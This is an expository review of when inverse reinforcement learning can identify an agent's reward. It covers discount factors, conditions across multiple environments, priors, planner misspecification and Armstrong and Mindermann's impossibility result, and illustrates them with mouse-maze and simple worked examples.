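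The analyst has to know both discount factors and be sure that the reward is the same in both cases. An experimenter cannot set a mouse's discount factor directly, but could end the trial with a fixed probability after each step. If the mouse maximises long-run value, this would have the same effect as lowering its discount factor, but only once the mouse had learned the risk.

The theorem also assumes exponential discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. This assumption may not hold for people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, that is, steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones.

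A deadline can serve a similar purpose with a single agent. As the deadline approaches, future rewards have less influence on the agent's choices, so its behaviour changes although the reward does not. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which these changes identify the reward. In the labyrinth, every node is within six steps of the entrance, so a deadline of seven steps would meet their conditions for a mouse that starts at the entrance and can also wait there. But the mouse would have to know the deadline, and the analyst would need to know the mouse's policy for each number of steps remaining, as well as any reward it gets at the end.

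### Several environments and the rank condition

The rewired room in the earlier example is a second environment. Rolland and colleagues give a computational test for whether two environments differ enough to identify a reward.

The agent has a different value function in each environment, so with two rooms and two environments there are four unknown values. Each press in each room must earn the same reward in both environments, which gives four equations. The rank is the number of these equations that are independent. An analyst can always add a constant to every reward, so one degree of freedom remains. With |S| states and two environments, the test therefore requires a rank of 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, and extend it to more environments.

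The rank for the original and rewired rooms is 3, as required. If the second environment were a copy of the first, the rank would be 2, and the second set of observations would add no information.

In a larger environment, a small change does little to identify the reward. Suppose an experimenter closes one corridor of the labyrinth, a mouse that tries to enter it stays where it is, and trying is as rewarding as before. Any remaining shaping term must then have the same potential at both ends of that corridor. This settles one of 126 unknowns, and the labyrinth has 126 corridors between its nodes, so the experimenter would have to close every corridor at some point to identify a reward for each action at each node.

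An analyst who wants only to predict behaviour in a particular new environment may not need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which any reward that fits two environments will produce the best policy in a third, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

Some parts of a reward cannot be inferred from demonstrations in any environment. Suppose the lights in a maze follow a timer that the mouse cannot affect. Any reward the mouse gets from darkness is the same whichever way it turns, so its choices do not reveal that reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the full reward when the state includes a variable like this. This does not matter while the mouse cannot control the lights, but if someone gave it a light switch, the inferred reward could not predict how the mouse would use it.

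### Features and priors

A third approach is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did with speed and collisions. This can identify the weights from a single environment, but the result depends on which features are chosen.

Two analysts model the agent that goes to B with probability 0.8 and stays there with probability 0.6, with γ at 0.9. One uses the features "being in B" and "pressing go", and finds weights of 1.20 and 0.49. The other uses "pressing go in A" and "pressing stay in B", and finds weights of 2.01 and 1.03. Both reward functions reproduce the behaviour exactly, and each is unique given its features. But if "go" and "stay" swap their effects in A, the first reward function predicts that the agent will press "go" there 36 per cent of the time, and the second predicts 97 per cent.

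Rolland and colleagues extend their rank condition to this case. With d features and two environments, the required rank is 2|S| + d − 1. If no combination of the features gives the same reward everywhere, a rank of 2|S| + d recovers the reward exactly, including the constant. The condition doesn't test whether the features include what the agent cares about.

In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) use a related restriction to combine data from several agents with different rewards in the same environment. They assume that all the rewards are mixtures of a few shared components, so an agent doesn't have to visit every state as long as other agents do. This helps with gaps in the data, but adding agents in the same environment doesn't supply the second set of transition probabilities that Rolland and colleagues' condition requires.

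Bayesian IRL replaces a strict restriction with a prior, which assigns each reward function a probability before the analyst sees any data. The prior produces a definite answer without adding evidence. If it makes the place agent three times as likely as the press agent, the place agent will still be three times as likely after a million presses in the original rooms.

Priors can also lead to odd choices of reward. Rawat and Rust report that an early rule for choosing a reward, from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, amounts to a prior that favours rewards of zero. Given the four presses in the original rooms, such a prior would pick an agent that gains 0.73 by staying in B, loses 0.73 by staying in A, and gets nothing for moving, rather than the press agent or the place agent. These rewards fit the behaviour just as well as the press agent's, and their total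 size is about half as large.

### What economists fix in advance

Dynamic discrete choice models, the econometric counterpart of IRL, have the same problem. Rawat and Rust describe what economists usually fix before they estimate a reward. Economists often assume the discount factor, and they assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities. They also either choose a formula for the reward with a small number of unknowns or fix the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in each state.

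Fixing the reward of an anchor action in each state supplies the one number per state that Theorem 1 leaves open. But the choice of anchor can matter a great deal, and Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". In the original rooms, where the agent chooses B 80 per cent of the time, setting the reward for the less frequent press in each room to zero gives the press agent's rewards. Setting the reward for "stay" to zero in both rooms instead gives 13.9 for moving from A to B and −13.9 for moving back. Both sets of rewards fit the agent's behaviour in these rooms perfectly. After the rewiring, the press agent still presses "go" in A 80 per cent of the time, while an agent with the second set of rewards almost always presses it.

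Setting one action's reward to zero is easier to defend when that action ends the decision process. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can stop at any point, and the researchers set the reward for stopping, and for everything after it, to zero. This fixes the potential h in adversarial IRL, so the method can be used even though the readers' rewards depend on their actions. A mouse in the labyrinth has no comparable exit, because home may well be attractive and the mouse can return to the labyrinth after going there.

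### How much data the restrictions require

The conditions so far concern what an analyst could learn from unlimited data. With real data, environments can pass the rank test and still be too similar to be useful. In the two rooms, a discount factor of 0.9 passes the test when paired with either 0.5 or 0.89. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the place agent's choices of B by nearly 12 percentage points, and about 50 presses would make this gap twice the standard error. Lowering it to 0.89 reduces them by only a quarter of a percentage point, and the same precision would take about 100,000 presses.

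Cao and colleagues warn about this problem, and Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result that the rank condition is not enough with finite data. The error in the inferred reward also depends on how much the transition probabilities differ between environments.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many trajectories. If each action has only one possible outcome and the features are right, the squared error is also proportional to the number of features, and no method can achieve a faster rate.

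The paper's measure of error gives more weight to reward changes that affect behaviour more. The guarantee assumes that every change in the weights affects behaviour. It can be extended to cases where some changes have no effect, but then it covers only the part of the reward that behaviour reveals. The results are mathematical, and the paper includes no experiments.

The choice of environments can matter as much as the number of demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learning program choose the environment for the next demonstration. The program tries each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. In their experiments, this matched other methods with up to five times fewer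 demonstrations. They also prove that, across the available environments, the resulting loss of reward falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. In other environments, part of the loss may remain however many demonstrations the program receives, because the available environments never reveal some of what matters there.

Adding memory to the state makes the shortage of data worse. In the task with two water spouts, extending the history from three trials to five raises the number of states from 64 to 1,024. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* notes that a fixed dataset then contains too few samples of each state.

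### What the switching models assume

The models that infer several intentions differ in which rewards they allow. The table applies the conditions above to each intention's reward, as if that intention's policy were already known.

| Model | What earns a reward | Is the reward unique in one known maze? |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | being at a location | the total at each moment, if staying put is an action |
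| Jha and colleagues' model | being at a location | yes, if staying put is an action |
| SWIRL without memory (S-1) | being at a location | yes, if staying put is an action |
| SWIRL with memory (S-2) | being at a location after a particular previous one | no |
| HIQL | each action at each location | no |
| PRISM | each action at each location | no |

In dynamic IRL, even when the total reward is unique, its division into maps may not be, because a different pair of maps with suitably adjusted weights can add up to the same total at every moment. This matters for interpretation because the researchers name the individual maps.

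Adding memory to SWIRL improves its predictions but removes the restriction that could have made its reward unique. In S-2, each state pairs the previous node with the present one. The mouse can move only to pairs that begin with its present node, so pairs with different first nodes can never be reached from the same state. In effect, a reward for reaching the port from the corridor is a reward for making that move. S-2 recovered the true rewards in simulation, but other rewards would have produced the same behaviour, so the fitting procedure presumably helped select the right ones. S-2 also predicted the real mice better than S-1, which is some evidence against rewards that depend on location alone.

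Sheng and colleagues' model, PRISM, uses a neural network with a memory of the trajectory to determine the active intention. It places no restriction on the reward for each action, and they fitted it to ten mice in a single maze. Although they describe reward functions as "transferable across dynamics", those data cannot show which of the many possible rewards would predict the mice's turns in a different maze.

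*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* represents the reward as a weighted sum of learned motifs, with weights that can change over time. Any claim that this reward is unique therefore depends on the motifs being the right ones.

All these models also have to infer which steps belong to which intention, and mistakes in that assignment carry over into the rewards. The different intentions do not count as separate demonstrators in Rolland and colleagues' sense, because their theorem needs the same reward in several environments. A mouse that switches intentions changes its reward while staying in the same environment.

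### Separate environments for animals and people

Experimenters could give mice more than one environment. With Pereira and colleagues' towers and removable walkways, they can change the routes through a maze. If the states were still the same numbered nodes, moving the water port in the labyrinth would leave the transition probabilities unchanged but would probably change the reward for each node. An analyst could instead define the reward by what the mouse finds, such as water, and assume that this reward stays the same when the port moves. In either kind of experiment, the mice would need time to learn the new arrangement and would have to be equally thirsty each time.

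When people demonstrate tasks for robots, creating a new environment can take less effort than collecting a new demonstration. Villin and colleagues point out that a laboratory can easily change an object's weight or starting position, and a driving simulator can change the road conditions, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

Outside the laboratory, analysts mostly have to rely on variation that has already occurred. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past data to show directly how drivers would respond to a lower one. Economists predicted the response from preferences they estimated under the high tax, so their forecast depended on the assumptions they used to identify those preferences.

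## The assumed link between goals and actions

The conditions for identifying a reward all assume that the analyst knows the planner, the rule that turns an agent's rewards into actions. Without that knowledge, even watching the agent in every possible environment would not reveal its goal. In the example with two rooms, the place agent likes being in room B and usually chooses it. Another agent could dislike B just as much but have a faulty planner that treats every loss as a gain. It would choose B exactly as often. Both agents would switch buttons if an experimenter rewired the buttons in room A, and they would behave alike in any other environment. Yet someone who wanted to help them would move only the second agent out of B.

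### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes an agent's errors and biases as well as its skill. To explain a person's behaviour, an analyst needs a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) is the person's policy. The paper assumes that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. A state can include the person's whole history and current environment, so the policy can cover any number of environments.

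Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy under some planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. A mouse that runs to the water port might want water, hate water or want something unrelated, if its planner sends it to the port regardless. The behaviour hardly restricts the planner either, since it rules out only planners that would not produce the observed policy under any reward function.

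An unknown planner is a worse problem than the one unknown number per state that remains under a known Boltzmann planner, because observing more environments can reduce the second ambiguity but not the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm by *regret*, the most reward a person could have received minus the reward they get. If a machine chooses between two options for a person, each worth anything from −1 to 1 to them, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when it picks an option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If the machine knows nothing about the person's reward, either choice could turn out that badly. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other rule has a better worst case. A 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply here, extends this result to whole policies. It shows that for any policy the machine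 follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations to complicated ones doesn't solve the problem, although it usually eliminates results of this kind. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward, which fit any behaviour without explaining it, and a fourth pair that reverses both the planner and the reward of a sensible explanation.

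| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns the observed policy | 0 for everything | They want nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They never make a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They always do the worst thing possible |
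| Reverses the sign of the reward, then plans sensibly | The sensible reward with its sign reversed | They want the opposite of what they seem to want |

A short program can build the three degenerate pairs from any pair that fits. It runs the planner on the reward to get the policy, then adds a few lines, such as "give 1 for the action this policy takes and 0 for the rest". The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits.

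The argument depends partly on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct explanation of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra lines are short, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the pair with zero reward still does well, because it takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a mixture that uses the zero-reward pair in half of all situations and the never-mistaken pair in the other half.

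The reversed pair is especially hard to exclude. Suppose a commuter always takes the quickest route to work. One program can describe this by finding the route with the lowest travel time, and another by finding the route with the highest value of minus travel time. The programs are about equally short. If an analyst takes travel time in the first program to be the reward, the analyst will conclude that the commuter wants long journeys but always chooses the quickest one. The length of the program doesn't show whether a number is a reward or a cost.

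### Is the correct explanation the simplest?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be. They conjecture, but do not prove, that these pairs are simpler than the correct one, mainly because a correct explanation must describe a person's biases in great detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to account for such differences. They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational and sometimes change their minds. They also note that thousands of years of thought about rationality have not produced a simple way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

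One can accept all of this and still doubt the conjecture. The correct pair may be complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and if people act by applying some way of thinking to some set of wants, the shortest program for their behaviour might do the same. Every degenerate pair would then contain the correct pair plus a few extra lines, and a strict search for the shortest program would find the correct pair first. The argument also seems to undermine ordinary science. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. Someone could always replace these with a list of every event and a "law" that reads out the list, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

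One argument for the conjecture is that the correct pair has to specify both the behaviour and how far each action falls short of what the person wants. Unless a short program can calculate those shortfalls from the behaviour, the correct pair must be longer than a degenerate one. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence that none exists. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because rival physical laws can predict different results for experiments that nobody has done, whereas all the pairs in the table make the same predictions about everything the person would ever do.

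The conjecture is therefore unsettled, but even if it is false, the reversed pair remains a problem. If the correct pair is the simplest, the reversed pair is only two minus signs longer. A language in which planners minimise their objective by default could remove that difference, so the analyst would be relying on an arbitrary choice of notation to distinguish what people want from what they want to avoid.

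Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which goals are plausible or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. Even a weak assumption can help a lot. For example, if the analyst assumes that people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, the only pair left in the table of four is the one in which the person never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people constantly judge each other's wants and errors, and often agree, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

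Knowing how an agent reaches its decisions can also help. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing confidently. She stays in. She may want to win money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging his hand by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both explain her decision. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether it relies on the cards or on Bob's confidence. They would first have to work out which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob, which is much harder in a brain than in a labelled computer program.

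### How wrong the planner can be

In practice, analysts usually assume a planner that seems about right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far an agent's true planner can differ from the assumed one before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They suppose the analyst has unlimited data and finds a reward function that reproduces the agent's policy under the assumed planner.

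They use two standards of success. The looser one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, while the stricter one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

They apply both standards to three common planners. One is a perfect maximiser, and another is HIQL's version of the Boltzmann agent, which ignores its own later mistakes. The third is a "causal entropy" agent, which gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, like the agent in Cao and colleagues' theorem.

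| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | none | none |
| Boltzmann | any, if the agent takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | a wrong noise scale |
| Causal entropy | some, but with no simple description | a wrong weight on the bonus |

Wrongly assuming a Boltzmann policy therefore does fairly little harm if the analyst only needs to know what is best for the agent. Suppose an agent takes the best of three arms 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent, however bad they are. This is not Boltzmann behaviour, because the agent chooses a disastrous arm as often as a slightly inferior one. An analyst who assumes a Boltzmann policy will misjudge how bad the other arms are but will identify the best one. A wrong noise scale does even less harm, since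 it only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant.

The model gives neither guarantee when a systematic bias makes the agent choose a worse action more often than the best one. The perfect-maximiser model cannot recover the full ranking of policies even when the agent does maximise perfectly, because reward functions with the same best policy can rank the other policies differently.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the looser standard. Yet analysts often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and HIQL, for instance, requires one to model the mouse. Exceptions arise when the analyst can restrict the reward enough. Skalse and Abate give the example of a reward function that rewards only one transition, such as arriving at the water port. The discount factor then does not affect which policy is best, so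 a wrong value need not matter.

### A discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a badly wrong reward. Their 2023 paper had presumed that the reward would be only slightly wrong. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of about 0.5 means that the rankings are nearly unrelated. If the agent's actions affect where it goes, the analyst cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor. The same is true of any error in the transition probabilities.

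One of their examples shows how this happens. An agent starts at home and can go to a park either directly or by way of a café. Its only reward is 1 for walking from the café to the park, and its discount factor is 0.9. The detour is therefore worth 0.9 and the direct route 0. With the noise scale at 1, the agent takes the detour 71 per cent of the time.

An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 needs rewards that also make the detour worth 0.9. If the direct route earns nothing, both of these will do:

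- 0 for walking to the café and 1.01 for walking on to the park, since 0.89 × 1.01 is 0.9
- 161.1 for walking to the café and −180 for walking on to the park, since 161.1 − 0.89 × 180 is also 0.9

The two sets of rewards differ by a shaping term, so the analyst cannot use the agent's behaviour to choose between them. But a shaping term cancels only at the discount factor it was made for. At the true discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 0.91 under the modest rewards and −0.9 under the extreme ones. A machine that used the extreme rewards with the true discount factor would rank the direct route above the detour, the opposite of the agent's preference.

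This reversal requires rewards about 200 times as large as the preference they explain, which few analysts would find plausible. A prior that favours small rewards would rule them out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their theorems describe the worst case, and that restricting the set of possible rewards could avoid it if the set still contains the true reward.

Over long delays, however, a small error in the discount factor can matter even when no reward is extreme. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 13 per cent at 0.98. If the true factor is 0.99, an analyst who assumes 0.98 would have to infer a reward nearly three times too large to explain the same effort. Published estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary a good deal, so errors of this size are likely.

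Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging in the worst case, even when the assumed planner is right. An agent that gains 0.01 from the left arm and loses 0.01 from the right takes the left arm 50.5 per cent of the time at a noise scale of 1. If the rewards are swapped, it takes the left arm 49.5 per cent of the time, so opposite preferences produce almost the same policy. Ruling out small rewards does not help, because a large shaping term can make the rewards look bigger without changing the agent's behaviour.

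Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites more encouraging evidence from a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues. The study found that wrong planners could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate planners reduced them. Improving the planner is therefore worthwhile even though no planner will be perfect.

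### Good predictions from the wrong goal

A model that assumes the wrong planner may still predict behaviour well, as Steinhardt and Evans explain in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all 100, but only if it is also right about how the task leads to the goal. If a small mistake there makes it mispredict two days, the model with the wrong goal scores better.

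A model with the right goal should arguably also predict finer details, such as which parts of the task the person takes most care over. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but warn that similar reasoning has failed before. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a simple chain of words predicted the next word better than tree-based models did.

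Steinhardt and Evans also simulated the effect of a wrong planner. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 whenever she does it, and finishing later lowers it very slightly more. She waits until the last day. The analyst wants to know how much she values finishing.

A perfect maximiser would do the task on the first day or not at all. After Alice has waited six days, a model that assumes a maximiser with some random noise therefore assigns a very high probability to her valuing finishing less than she dislikes the work. When she then does the task, the model attributes her whole record to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. Steinhardt and Evans also tried a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over short delays. That model never assigned a high probability to Alice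 not caring.

A simple example shows how Alice can care about finishing and still wait. Suppose doing the work is worth −1 to her, finishing is worth 2.5, and the benefit arrives the day after she does the work. She divides each value by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.5/2, or 0.25. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or 0.33, so she puts it off. She makes the same comparison each morning until the last day. The only alternative then is to get nothing, so she works. Under the maximiser model, her eight days of waiting count as evidence of indifference, even though she values finishing two and a half times as much as she dislikes the work.

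### Learning false beliefs from known goals

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies when the analyst has to infer both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone. If the analyst already knows what someone wants on some tasks, that person's behaviour on those tasks is evidence about their planner, which the analyst can then use to infer what they want on other tasks. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps met "significant practical challenges".

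*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) simplifies the problem by considering only one kind of error, false beliefs about what actions do. Such beliefs can easily mislead an analyst. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An analyst who assumes the person knew it was closed would conclude that they wanted a walk.

Reddy and colleagues assume that people act like Boltzmann agents in an imagined world, where actions may have different effects from those in the real one. They first use training tasks with known rewards to find the imagined transition probabilities that make people's actions most likely. They then keep these probabilities fixed while inferring what people want on new tasks.

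One training task is not enough to infer what a demonstrator believes the buttons do. If the only task is to reach a particular square, any button would be a sensible choice for someone who believes that every button leads straight there. Adding a task with a different target helps to rule out this belief, because the same press cannot lead to both squares.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated users in a 7 by 7 grid, where any of the 49 squares could be the target. The users were wrong about which button moved them in which direction. The method learned their beliefs more accurately when it had more targets to train on, and when users mixed up the buttons in the same way on every square rather than differently from square to square.

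Standard IRL, which assumed that the users understood the buttons, failed to recover their rewards. It succeeded once the researchers gave it a learned estimate of the users' beliefs about the buttons. A method that tried to learn the beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis.

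They then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine landing sites served as a training task. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The method found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game with weaker forces.

The researchers used this result to help the players. At each key press, the program worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go next, then fired whichever thruster would bring it closest to that position and motion in the real game. This did not require knowing which site the player was aiming for. Each person played 45 games with this help and 45 without it, and the researchers varied which came first. With help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. On a scale from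 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions was 5.25 with help and 2.75 without it. They also switched between actions more quickly with help, making 84 a minute instead of 18.

The learned model was clearly useful, but the study is weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs about gravity. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which could make the game easier for someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly. The study compared playing with and without help, but did not include a version that only slowed the game down. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people may know how the world works but plan with a simpler version of it because the full calculation is too hard.

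### Learning a policy for each known goal

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) starts with a list of possible goals and some demonstrations of each, and learns a separate policy for each goal by imitation instead of modelling the planner. The policies also learn any detours or habits in the demonstrations. When someone starts a new journey, the method compares their first few actions with what each policy would do and picks the goal whose policy matches best.

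Suppose someone can walk from home to a shop in the north-east or an office in the south-east. On trips to the shop, they always go north first because they like the park, although going east first would be just as short. If they set off east, an observer who assumes only that they take a shortest route cannot tell where they are going, but one who has seen their earlier walks can guess that it is the office.

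Elhadad and colleagues built a grid version of this example and compared their method with an existing one that uses reinforcement learning to learn an efficient policy for each goal, without demonstrations. They also tested both methods on agents that made unnecessary turns before every action and on agents that took shortest paths without extra turns. Both missed goals and false identifications lower the F1 scores below, which range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The cloned policies come from the simplest version of GRAIL, which uses behaviour cloning.

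| Behaviour | Possible goals | Share of the journey seen | Existing method | Cloned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual route | 2 | 20–40% | 0.3–0.5 | 1.00 |
| Unnecessary turns | 4 | 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Unnecessary turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Shortest path | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Cloning helped most when the agents had habits that the existing method could not account for. When the agents took the shortest path, the existing method did better than cloning, although another version of GRAIL scored 0.92 with six goals. The cloned policies needed only seven training demonstrations per goal in both the tests with unnecessary turns and those with shortest paths.

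The perfect score for habitual routes is less surprising than it may seem, because the researchers programmed the habits and used the same ones in the training and test journeys. The experiments do show that a method can recognise a goal without assuming that the agent pursues it efficiently. But GRAIL doesn't discover what the agent wants, because the demonstrations are already labelled with their goals.

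### What carries over to a new task

Both methods rely on someone knowing the goal during training. In Lunar Lander, the researchers told the players the rules and assumed they were trying to land. If a player had enjoyed crashing, the program would have attributed the crashes to strange beliefs about gravity. The assumption is reasonable for volunteers in an experiment, but it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an analyst cannot avoid.

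The methods differ in how they handle a new goal. Reddy and colleagues infer a person's beliefs, which should apply whatever the person wants, so these beliefs can also help interpret a task with an unfamiliar goal. GRAIL learns only what the agent does for each goal on its list, so it cannot recognise any other goal. Elhadad and colleagues did not test whether GRAIL's policies still work if the environment changes.

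To infer people's goals on a new task, an analyst has to assume that their beliefs and biases are the same as on earlier tasks. Reddy and colleagues assume that a player's beliefs stay fixed, which is most plausible for someone who has had some practice but still finds the controls difficult. But their own players may have been changing. Players rated their agreement that they had improved over time at an average of 5.83 out of 7 when they had help, and 3.08 when they did not. Biases can also vary between tasks. For example, someone who puts off writing papers may pay every bill on the day it arrives.

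An experimenter could apply the same approach to the labyrinth mice by treating water as the known goal of thirsty mice running to the port, learning a planner from those runs, and using it to infer what the mice want when they explore. But this assumes that mice plan their exploration in the same way as a run to the port, which is doubtful because Rosenberg and colleagues' simulated walker explored almost as efficiently as real mice without planning.

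## The rule for switching between intentions

In a model with several intentions, the rewards and the planner share the work of explaining behaviour with the rule for switching between intentions. The model's forecast for the next action is an average of the intentions' policies:

P(a) = w₁π₁(a | s) + w₂π₂(a | s) + …

Each weight w is the probability that an intention is active, given what has happened so far. The policies come from the rewards and the planner, and the weights come from the switching rule. A flexible enough switching rule can reproduce the behaviour even if the rewards contain nothing about what the agent wants.

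### A route stored in the switching rule

HIQL allows four actions at each node of the labyrinth: left, right, reverse and stay. Suppose an analyst fits four intentions, each of which always produces a different one of these actions. Suppose also that the next intention depends on the present intention and location, as in SWIRL. Because the present intention and location determine which node the mouse reaches next, the switching rule can make each intention active at that node exactly as often as real mice take the corresponding action there.

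This model predicts as well as any policy based on location alone, including one that takes thirsty mice to the water port. But the switching rule contains the whole route. The four reward functions describe only actions and have nothing to do with water, so it would be a mistake to report them as four goals.

Ke and colleagues did not get a result like this from SWIRL. Their segments were long, and their rewards depended on location, which makes it hard to reward left turns everywhere. HIQL has a reward for each action, but its switching rule has no information about location, so the rule cannot store a route. The risk is greatest in a model that combines rewards for each action with a flexible switching rule, as PRISM does.

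### What the next intention can depend on

HIQL's switching rule is memoryless, so how long a mouse has been "thirsty" does not affect its chance of becoming "tired". Thirst and fatigue presumably build up over time, and *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* lists relaxing this assumption as future work. The assumption matters less when an analyst only wants to label a recording, because HIQL infers the intention at each step from the actions before and after it. If mice usually turn for home at the port, the inferred switches will cluster there even though the rule makes switching equally likely at every location.

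In SWIRL, location can replace some of the missing history. Ke and colleagues reason that a mouse still near the port has probably just drunk and will look for something else, while one far away may have been gone long enough to be thirsty again. This inference fails for a mouse that has wandered near the port for ten minutes.

PRISM uses a recurrent neural network to keep a running summary of the whole trajectory, which it can use to count visits or track how long ago something happened. The table shows how many learned parameters each rule has for three intentions in the labyrinth.

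| Model | The next intention depends on | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| HIQL | the present intention | 6 |
| SWIRL | the present intention and location | 762 |
| PRISM | the trajectory so far | about 50,000 |

A rule that predicts switches well may not explain them. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* makes this point about tables of transition probabilities, which describe how often one behaviour follows another but not why. Giving a model more memory also allows more explanations of the same behaviour. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies reward machines, which consist of nodes, each with its own reward, and rules for moving between them when certain events occur. Different reward machines can account for the same behaviour, even if an analyst knows exactly how the agent behaves after every possible history.

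### How PRISM works

At each step, the network in PRISM receives an observation, updates its summary and gives each intention a weight. The model then compares the intentions by how well they explain the action. The probability that intention k was active at step i is

P(zᵢ = k) = f_k π_k(aᵢ | sᵢ) ÷ Σ f_j π_j(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where f_k is the network's weight for intention k, π_k is that intention's Boltzmann policy, and the sum runs over all the intentions. For example, suppose the network gives "water" a weight of 0.7, "home" 0.2 and "explore" 0.1, and the mouse makes a turn that has a probability of 0.8 under "water", 0.1 under "home" and 0.3 under "explore". The products are 0.56, 0.02 and 0.03, so "water" was active with a probability of 92 per cent.

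PRISM then trains the network to produce weights closer to these probabilities. It also infers a new reward function for each intention, using the same equations as HIQL. Unlike HIQL, PRISM counts each step towards every intention in proportion to its probability. The cycle then repeats.

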